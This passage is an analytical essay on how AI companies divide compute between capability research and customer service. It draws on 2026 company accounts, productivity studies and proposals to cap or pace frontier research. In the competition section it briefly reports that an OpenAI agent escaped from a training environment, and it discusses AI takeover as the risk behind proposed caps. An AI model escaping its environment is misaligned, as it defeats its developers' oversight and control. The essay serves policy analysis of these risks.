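An amendment in November added third-quarter results. Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year ones, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

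Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, about 77% more than in the second. Revenue grew by 47%, so revenue per dollar of total compute spending fell from $2.08 to $1.72. This fall doesn't show whether Anthropic moved compute towards research or towards customers, because higher machine prices would lower the ratio even if the split stayed the same.

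The new accounts also show that Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for 2025 is plausible. Sacra gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months of that year, an average of $1.5 billion a quarter. Epoch AI's total would leave $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is between that average and the roughly $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026. This comparison does not test how Epoch AI divided the total.

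### What companies do when machines run short

A yearly average hides changes within the year, such as OpenAI's move of compute from research to its image generator in March 2025.

The constant-rate model gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a move. Suppose a company uses 60% of its machines for improvement, and its efficiency would grow at a rate of 0.5 a year if it used all of them. If it moves every machine to customers for one week, it produces two and a half times its normal output that week, but its efficiency afterwards stays about 0.6% below where it would have been. Without discounting, the total lost output exceeds that week's extra output after about three years.

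Moving the machines for a month instead would multiply the gain and the loss by about the same factor, so the break-even point would hardly change. The decision depends more on what the extra customers are worth. If people who cannot use a new product leave for good, serving them can be worth more than serving the same number of ordinary requests, and the company may be right to delay research even with a long horizon. Anthropic avoids some of the loss by scheduling training around peak hours.

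A company can also rent more machines at short notice for a higher price, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. This makes sense only if the company expects the last machine-hour it rents to be worth at least that price. We can't infer from the price whether serving customers or doing research was worth that much, because a machine rented for customers also frees one for research.

For later years, Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. At the third quarter's rate of spending, that would last almost 23 years, so the company must expect its yearly bill to grow a lot. These contracts determine much of the compute stock, *C*, well in advance, but they don't determine the improvement share. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different types of chips at different cloud providers (Forlini,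 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Such software should make it easier to change what a machine does from one day to the next.

### Models that work for their own developer

AI companies use some of their inference for their own staff. Anthropic reported that its internal use of its model, Claude, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, equivalent to doubling every month (Neely, 2026, *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*). In April, the monthly value of this use first exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, not counting pay in shares.

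Anthropic calculated this value at list prices, what a customer would have paid for the same use. Neely points out that the company doesn't pay itself retail prices, and the German news report *KI vor Menschen?* (2026) calls the comparison a calculation trick. The true cost was probably far lower. If a dollar of compute earns at least $5.46 from customers, then a dollar's worth of use at list prices needs at most 18 cents of compute. In April, an amount of internal use that matched staff spending at list prices would then have cost less than a fifth of that spending. The cost could be higher if employees use larger or less efficient models than customers do.

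Internal use may still have become a large part of Anthropic's compute by September. If it doubled every month, it was about 30 times its April level. But the growth may have been uneven, and the value of that use also rises when employees switch to a more expensive model, even if they do no more work.

Not all of a company's internal AI use is improvement compute. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's own researchers, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. As employees adopted these tools, they produced more code, but they also closed more sales and processed more contracts. An agent that drafts a sales contract helps bring in revenue but does not raise efficiency.

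Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even for employees in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Some employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. If nobody has time to check or use the extra output, doubling the compute for internal agents will add much less than double the useful work.

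### Why the categories can mislead

Denain and Wu warn that a dollar buys different amounts of compute for different purposes, so shares of spending don't equal shares of compute. Chips stand idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait between runs. Denain and Wu also assume that chips run further below their top speed in reinforcement learning than in the first stage of training. At $2 per chip-hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations if the chip they assume reaches 25% of its top speed, and 1.8 × 10¹⁷ if it reaches 10%. A company that spent equal amounts at each speed would perform 71% of its operations at the higher speed.

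Compute prices also vary with the contract. Suppose Anthropic's short-term compute cost twice as much as its other compute, and that it had no short-term compute in the second quarter. Its total compute would then have grown only about 32% from the second quarter to the third, although its spending grew 77%. If all the short-term machines served customers, research's share of spending would also be smaller than its share of machines.

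Final training runs count as improvement compute, but a company that must release a new model every few months to keep its customers could reasonably treat them as a cost of production. Counting them as compute for doing tasks would lower MiniMax's improvement share from 79% to about 61%, and Z.ai's from 95% to about 84%.

### Do the shares match the models?

Every company in these accounts does both kinds of work at once, as is best in the models with diminishing returns. None follows the all-or-nothing plan of the constant-rate model. The table shows what would have to be true for each observed share to be the best one, under four sets of assumptions.

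The first two columns assume that value rises with the logarithm of output and that the growth rate under full investment, *g*, is 0.5 a year. One gives the horizon that would justify the share without discounting, and the other gives the discount rate that would justify it without an end date. The third column uses the long-run share formula for research done by people, and gives the lowest returns to research, *r*, that could justify the share. The last column compares *g* with *h*, the growth rate when every machine serves customers, for a company that cares only about growth and has diminishing returns in both activities.

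| Company and improvement share | Years left | Discount rate | Minimum *r* | *g* divided by *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: 60% | 5 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026: 67% | 6 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| MiniMax: 79% | 9.5 | 0.11 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Z.ai: 95% | 43 | 0.02 | 20 | 4.5 |

Anthropic's compute shares look reasonable in the first two columns. Many investors would accept a horizon of five or six years, or a discount rate of 20% for a risky company. The third column is less favourable, since most central estimates of *r* are close to 1. But if AI does the research, the minimum *r* equals the share, so an *r* of 0.67 would be enough for 2026. The real company is probably between the two cases.

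Anthropic seems to expect the higher returns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to reach recursive self-improvement. Rijo reports that the company added in its November amendment that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Because these forecasts come from a company selling stock, they are better evidence of why it devoted a high share of its compute to improvement than of whether that choice was right.

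A lack of customers is a much easier explanation for Z.ai's share than a 43-year horizon. The company earned only $27 million in revenue in six months. If customers wanted no more than $9 million of inference, any additional machines assigned to them would have stood idle, so the company could put the rest of its compute into research without giving up any output. A high improvement share can therefore reflect weak demand rather than a long horizon.

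Even where the numbers look reasonable, the fit is weak evidence, because different assumptions can justify the same share, and a free choice of *g*, the horizon and the discount rate can make almost any share look optimal. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency corresponds to a growth rate of about 1.1. If a company achieved that on its own with 60% of its compute, *g* would be about 1.8 instead of 0.5. The horizon that justifies a 60% share would then fall from five years to 1.4, and the discount rate would rise from 0.20 to 0.73.

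The company's goals are also uncertain. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. A model that counts only output or growth may give the wrong split of compute for such a company, even with perfect data.

A harder test of a model is whether companies change their split in the direction it predicts. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of inference more than tripled. If that tripled *h* and left *g* unchanged, a company that cared only about growth should have cut its improvement share from 60% to about 14%, but Anthropic's share apparently rose. That would still be the right response if *g* had more than tripled too, or if there were few additional customers to serve or machines to buy. The accounts do not show which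 was true.

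## Why the returns to improvement are hard to see

Managers can misjudge what improvement is worth, even though they have far better data on their own company than outsiders do. If they move machines from improvement to tasks, output rises the same day, but efficiency suffers months later. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call the result a capability trap. They studied factories and engineering departments, but their model also fits a computing cluster.

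### The capability trap

In the model, output equals capability multiplied by time spent working, which is the formula for daily output with capability in place of efficiency. Repenning and Sterman add that capability erodes as machines wear out and procedures become outdated, so some improvement work is needed just to maintain it.

Suppose the software on the cluster of 100 machines loses 5% of its efficiency each month as customers' tasks change, and each machine assigned to improvement adds 0.0025 to efficiency per month. Twenty machines then keep efficiency at 1, and the other 80 finish 80 tasks a day. The table shows daily output if the operator keeps this split, cuts the number of improvement machines to 10, or increases it to 30.

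| Month | Keep 20 | Cut to 10 | Raise to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| 3 | 80 | 86 | 73 |
| 6 | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| 12 | 80 | 71 | 85 |
| 24 | 80 | 59 | 94 |
| Long run | 80 | 45 | 105 |

A manager who reviewed both changes after three months would keep the cut and cancel the investment. Total output since the cut stays ahead of the original plan until month 12, and total output under the larger investment does not catch up with that plan until month 16.

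Cutting improvement becomes a trap when managers respond to falling output with further cuts. Suppose the operator must finish 85 tasks a day and uses as many machines as that takes. This leaves 15 machines for improvement in month 1, 11 in month 4 and 4 in month 7. In month 8, even all 100 machines cannot finish 85 tasks. Lowering the target to 80 after month 4 would not stop the decline, because 80 tasks would by then take more than 85 machines, leaving too few to maintain the cluster's efficiency.

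Managers rarely learn that skipping improvement work lowers later output, because the early results support the wrong explanation. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more hours of work per person each week and pressures the staff to deliver them. The staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement. The manager sees a six-hour gain and concludes that people had been slacking, which overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When output later falls, the manager is likely to apply more pressure.

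A cut can seem harmless for even longer if the system was improving at the time. In the example, 30 machines raise efficiency from 1 to about 1.11 by month 6. If the operator then moves five of them to tasks, efficiency keeps rising, but more slowly.

### Evidence from factories

The model grew out of fieldwork at a large American carmaker. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) drew on 64 interviews to compare two improvement programs led by the same executive. One cut the average time to make a product from about 15 days to less than one day. The other, which introduced a new way of designing products, missed most of its goals. Engineers said they had no time to learn the new tools while meeting their deadlines, but managers blamed a lack of discipline.

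Delays help explain the difference. Factory staff could see results within months, but a design project takes years, and the company had little data on whether the new process worked. The researchers chose the two programs because one had clearly succeeded and the other had failed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Its mechanics were so busy with breakdowns that they had little time to prevent them. Du Pont began training staff with a simulation game in which preventive work first makes results worse and then better. At plants that adopted the program by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell an average of 20%, but rose 7% at 23 comparable plants. The plants that took part may have been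 better managed to begin with, so the program may not have caused the whole difference.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, which might have ended the program if managers had not expected the increase. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the plant from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Members of the team had known how to do this for eight years.

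### When improvement work only looks productive

The opposite mistake is to continue improvement work that achieves little. A research team can run more experiments and write more code every month while the system barely gets better at its tasks. The team's managers may not notice if they judge the team by how much work it does.

Software teams that use AI are an example. CircleCI, which runs automated tests on new code, analysed 28 million test runs. O'Reilly reports that the number of runs rose by 59%, but that the median team got 7% fewer changes into the main version of its software. A few very active teams may explain part of the gap, since they can raise the overall figure without affecting the median. But the share of successful builds also fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years, so some of the extra code was probably not ready to use.

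Anthropic's own figures show a similar gap. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and internal systems. The company also said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast. Earlier in the year, its staff had estimated that the models made them about four times as productive. The staff's estimate and the company's can both be true if other steps take as long as before, and The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at the company.

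### What developers believed and what METR measured

People who use a tool every day can be wrong about whether it saves them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomized trial for METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

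| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20 minutes, but it had added 19. Their forecasts predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they were not bad at estimating in general. With AI, they spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking its work. They also wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so a manager who counted lines would have recorded a large gain.

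The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, among experts working on large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing it to other settings, and the tools have improved greatly since. The study included only 16 developers, so the size of the effect was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported that returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which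 AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to keep developers in the trial.

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much faster AI made their work and, separately, how much more valuable. The median answer for speed was a factor of 3, but the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a chart in half an hour that would have taken five hours by hand, a tenfold gain in speed. If the chart is worth only as much as an hour of the researcher's usual work, the gain in value is twofold.

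Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could check published work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Most people METR invited by email did not reply, so the results may not represent technical workers in general.

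### More ideas than scientists can test

Saving time can add little to the final result if a later step limits the work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, but many reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out that scientists also spent some of the saved time checking the AI's output.

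Suppose a laboratory can test eight ideas a month, and AI raises the number it produces from ten to 16. The backlog now grows by eight ideas a month instead of two. The laboratory still benefits if it can tell which ideas are promising, because the best eight of 16 should be better than the best eight of ten. AI may therefore have sped up discovery even though the backlog is growing faster, but the growing backlog suggests that the laboratory would achieve more by spending its next dollar on testing.

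### How Anthropic measures its own AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. For the first measure, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude took at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work but did none of it without people.

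IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" if it can do most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise.

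The raters are versions of the model they are rating, so they may give it too much credit. If that bias stayed constant, the trend would still be informative, but a new version of the rater could change the results even if the work had not changed. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so they can check such figures.

A threshold can also exaggerate the speed of a change. If many tasks were just short of "AI-led" in February, a small improvement in Claude could have moved them all past the threshold by August. For the same reason, the measure could have stayed near zero earlier while Claude was improving quickly.

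The 26% also doesn't show how much faster research has become. If that part of the work took 26% of working time, and Claude now did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

Anthropic's figures on compute cover a single week in July. The company cautions that safety research needs less compute than training large models, so safety research's share of compute does not reflect the total effort spent on it.

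Even an operator who measures efficiency directly may notice an acceleration late. When ten of the cluster's machines work on design, the efficiencies reached through repeated and compounding improvement differ by less than 20% for more than seven months. During that time, an operator whose estimates can be off by 20% cannot tell whether progress is accelerating.

### Checks and what they cost

An operator can detect both mistakes by keeping a fixed set of tasks that nobody uses to guide improvements, and running each new version on them. On the cluster, running 200 test tasks a month would take about 200 machine-days, a third of the monthly capacity of 20 improvement machines. Testing once a quarter would reduce this share to a ninth, but a decline could then go unnoticed for three months. The test is also imprecise. If two equally good versions are tested on different sets of 200 tasks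 and each solves about half, their scores can easily differ by nearly 10 percentage points by chance. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces this difference.

The set also has to change as customers' needs change. The operator can keep the results comparable by running the old and new sets side by side for a while, though this requires more testing. Comparing people with and without AI is even harder. METR suggests assigning everyone the same tasks, so that participants cannot hold back the ones they want to use AI for. But it expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because the people working without AI will take longer to finish.

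Comparing versions at equal compute prevents the operator from mistaking the effect of extra compute for greater efficiency. If a new version uses two machine-days per task, the old one should get two as well, perhaps for a second attempt. Testing both on 200 tasks would take 800 machine-days, more than the 20 improvement machines provide in a month. Testing on 50 tasks would take only 200 machine-days, but if each version ran on a separate set of tasks, luck alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points between their success rates.

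A minimum improvement share directly protects against the capability trap. In the successful programs that Repenning and Sterman studied, managers often reserved the time saved by earlier improvements for further improvement, but at Du Pont, later staff cuts limited how far the program could spread. If the cluster's operator always keeps 20 machines on improvement, the cluster cannot meet the target of 85 tasks a day. The operator must turn away five tasks a day but avoids the later collapse.

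When the horizon is short, the minimum can reduce the number of tasks completed. If the cluster will shut down in five months, cutting improvement from 20 machines to ten yields about 860 more tasks, but a fixed minimum would prevent that cut. The operator should therefore drop the minimum near the end. The minimum also guarantees only that improvement work takes place, not that it achieves anything, so the operator still needs the fixed tasks to measure its effect.

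## Competition and proposals to cap the improvement share

The models so far have a single operator, but what an AI company earns from a better system also depends on how good its rivals' systems are. Rivalry can push each company's improvement share above or below the level that would be best for all of them. In late 2026, researchers and AI companies proposed several ways to limit that share or the capability it produces.

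### When the leader takes most of the market

Suppose two firms have 100 machines each, and each chooses an improvement share of 20% or 60% for this year. Every machine that serves customers earns 1 unit. Next year the firms divide a market worth 200 units. The firm with the better system gets 80% of the market, or each gets half if the systems are equally good.

If every firm has an improvement share of 20%, each earns 80 units this year and 100 next year. If firm A alone raises its share to 60%, it earns 40 units this year but 160 next year.

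| Improvement shares | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both 20% | 180 | 180 |
| A 60%, B 20% | 200 | 120 |
| A 20%, B 60% | 120 | 200 |
| Both 60% | 140 | 140 |

Whatever B does, A earns 20 units more by choosing 60%. The same is true of B, so both choose 60% and earn 140 each, although each would have earned 180 if both had chosen 20%. Choosing 60% reduces this year's income by 40 units but protects or wins 30% of next year's market, so the race starts once that market is worth more than about 133 units.

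Economists found a similar result for patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gets exclusive rights to it. In "Market Structure and Innovation" (1979), Glenn Loury showed that each firm in such a race invests more than is best for society because it ignores that others are doing the same work.

The result changes if research makes the whole market more valuable. If both firms invested 60% and this raised next year's market above 280 units, each would earn more than if both invested 20%. The table also omits effects on anyone but the two firms. Customers may benefit from better models even when the firms only take sales from each other, and people outside the market may suffer if a firm rushes out an unsafe one.

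### When rivals can copy the results

Suppose a firm with a 60% improvement share makes a discovery that adds 60 units to next year's market, and its rival copies the discovery immediately. The two systems are then always equally good, so the firms split the market evenly.

| Improvement shares | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both 20% | 180 | 180 |
| A 60%, B 20% | 170 | 210 |
| A 20%, B 60% | 210 | 170 |
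| Both 60% | 200 | 200 |

A firm that makes the discovery gives up 40 units and gets back only 30, because its rival gets the other 30. Both firms therefore choose 20% and earn 180 each, although they would each earn 200 if both invested more.

Most real cases lie between these extremes, because copying takes time. If the leader keeps 80% of the market until its rival catches up, a lead of about seven weeks is enough to make both firms invest, which corrects the underinvestment. But if each discovery adds only 20 units to the market, a lead of more than five and a half months makes both firms invest and leaves each with 160 units instead of 180. Rivalry can help or hurt the firms, depending on how much the research is worth.

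Copying has a similar effect in the long-run model in which value rises with the logarithm of output. In that model, the best improvement share was 80% when full investment gave a growth rate of 0.5 and the discount rate was 0.1. If a firm's income depends on its lead, and rivals close the gap at a rate of 0.1 a year, the firm should add that rate to its discount rate, which lowers its best share to 60%. If rivals close the gap at a rate of 0.4, which removes about a third of any lead each year, the firm should do no research.

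Studies of the wider economy suggest that copying usually matters more than racing. In "Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects by measuring how similar American firms were in the technologies they used and the products they sold. A firm tended to benefit from research by firms with similar technology and to lose from research by firms with similar products. The benefits were larger, so the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm doing the research. In "Measuring the Social Return to R&D" (1998), Charles Jones and John Williams conservatively estimated that the best level of research investment was two to four times the actual level.

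These are averages across many industries, and they measure economic output. They don't include the risk of a serious accident, which is the main reason people give for slowing AI research.

In AI, a rival can copy through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company reveals outputs whenever it serves customers, so the compute that earns its revenue can also shorten its lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker models to distill from and less advanced algorithms to steal. A leader therefore loses less by slowing if its followers depend on copying, but not if a rival does equally good research of its own.

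Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives a different reason why the United States could slow down without falling behind China. Parrack argues that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which slower research would not remove. The argument depends on keeping that advantage, so it would not hold if export controls on chips failed.

### What the companies say about their rivals

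In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in September that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that worsens AI's risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies can also compete on safety, because a reputation for responsible practices attracts staff and sometimes customers. Competing on safety works best for a leading company, but Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up everyone else.

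OpenAI's leaders take a more favourable view of competition. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also report a case in which caution put OpenAI at a disadvantage. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". In the race table, a firm that is the only one to cut its improvement share falls from 140 units to 120.

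Commentators have read Anthropic's October filing as a commitment to the race. Mowshowitz, who sees recursive self-improvement as the core business plan, summarizes the company as claiming that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. This is his interpretation, not a quotation. The filing gives the company's public purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, and this statement mentions neither speed nor rivals. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning that models may develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies have to list such risks when they sell shares, so the warning does not show whether Anthropic takes this risk more seriously than the risk of falling behind.

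Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down alone. A month later, the company did slow down alone to a limited extent. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

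### Moving compute from research to customers

An agreement could remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone, but each company would need to know that the others were keeping to it. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, made a detailed proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026). They want AI companies to publish how they divide their compute, have an outside auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from capability research.

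A company would first record every job on its machines, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. It would convert the different chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. Every two weeks, it might then publish the totals, its methods, an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that aren't capability research. Dean and Larsen would like these reports to carry legal liability, for instance as part of a company's financial disclosures.

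They illustrate the proposal with made-up figures for one company:

| Use of compute (example figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the data used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capability share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Some compute both does tasks and improves the system, so customer work counts toward this share if the company later trains on it. The company's use of its own models also counts if it contributes to capability research. The initial 66% happens to be close to the improvement share that Anthropic's accounts imply for early 2026.

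The main attraction of a cap is that present users gain while research slows. In the example, the compute that serves customers rises from 21% to 52% of the total, and safety research nearly triples. A complete pause would leave the research machines idle or force the company to find another use for them. If the companies are in the first kind of race, a cap can also raise their profits. But if rivals copy everything immediately, the companies already invest too little in improvement, and a cap would prevent them from investing more.

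Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the related choice of whether to take extra compute for safety research from customers or from capability research. Customers are the better source if finishing the most advanced systems sooner would greatly improve the services people get. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. In the main calculation, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, reduced the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous case. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

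This is evidence against giving customers most of the compute that a cap releases, but it is weaker evidence about whether a cap is useful. The regulator in Gan's model can delay each new capability only up to a deadline, which limits what slower research can achieve. The probabilities are also inputs and outputs of a model, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts.

### How much a cap would slow research

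Reducing the capability share from 66% to 20% cuts research compute by 70%. Under the research equation, progress initially slows by 70% if nobody duplicates work (λ = 1), but only by 45% if λ is 0.5, because the company can drop its least useful experiments.

Total compute also keeps growing. If a company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for raw compute in 2026, then after 15 months 20% of it equals what 66% was at the start. Research compute grows as it would without the cap, but 15 months later. To hold it constant, the companies would have to lower the cap every year or also limit their total compute.

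In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think the delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the year to prepare a more durable policy. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

Better AI researchers could also offset the delay. In the earlier example with returns to research, *r*, of 1.3, the cap postpones the acceleration but does not prevent it. Efficiency becomes infinite in just under seven months. If that assumes a 66% share, a 20% share would extend the time to about 22 months.

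Another objection is that serving customers also leads to growth, because the revenue funds later research. Suppose the extra revenue raised the growth of the compute stock from 2.6-fold to threefold a year. Research compute under the cap would take more than eight years to exceed what it would have been without the cap. If growth rose to fourfold, it would take less than three years. The objection is therefore weak against a cap meant to last a year and much stronger against a permanent one, unless a chip shortage prevents companies from spending the revenue.

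The boundary between safety and capability research is harder to define. A study of why a model ignores instructions could make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit there are many edge cases. A strict boundary could discourage safety work that also improves capability, while a loose one would let capability research continue if it were labeled as safety work.

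Companies could also misreport their figures, either deliberately or because staff have an incentive to interpret the rules generously. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown by itself, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports a capability share of 20% could have an actual share of 26%.

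### Waiting periods and limits on capability

Other proposals restrict what a company does with its models instead of capping the improvement share. Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model for AI research until some time after training it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for each model that advances the frontier, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation.

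Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous capability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days could add a year to a year and a half. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

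elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period has more effect in the long run, so they would ideally combine the two.

Altman and Brockman propose limits on capability itself. AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

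They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's perplexity figures the week before. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

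A limit based on perplexity avoids one weakness of a compute cap. If better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same compute, perplexity falls even though the compute share does not change. However, perplexity leaves out the later stages of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool, but argues that a complete set of rules would need to mitigate the drawbacks of a limit based on it.

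Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. It compared openly available reasoning models whose underlying models had equal perplexity. Their scores on an index of many tests still improved about 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models behave similarly, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, since companies would shift more of their research to later stages of training.

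Most of these limits, including those that never mention compute, would need the audits that Dean and Larsen propose. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any restriction on research by using machines that nobody monitors. An auditor who checks a waiting period therefore has to know what all the company's machines are doing, which is most of the information needed to check its improvement share.
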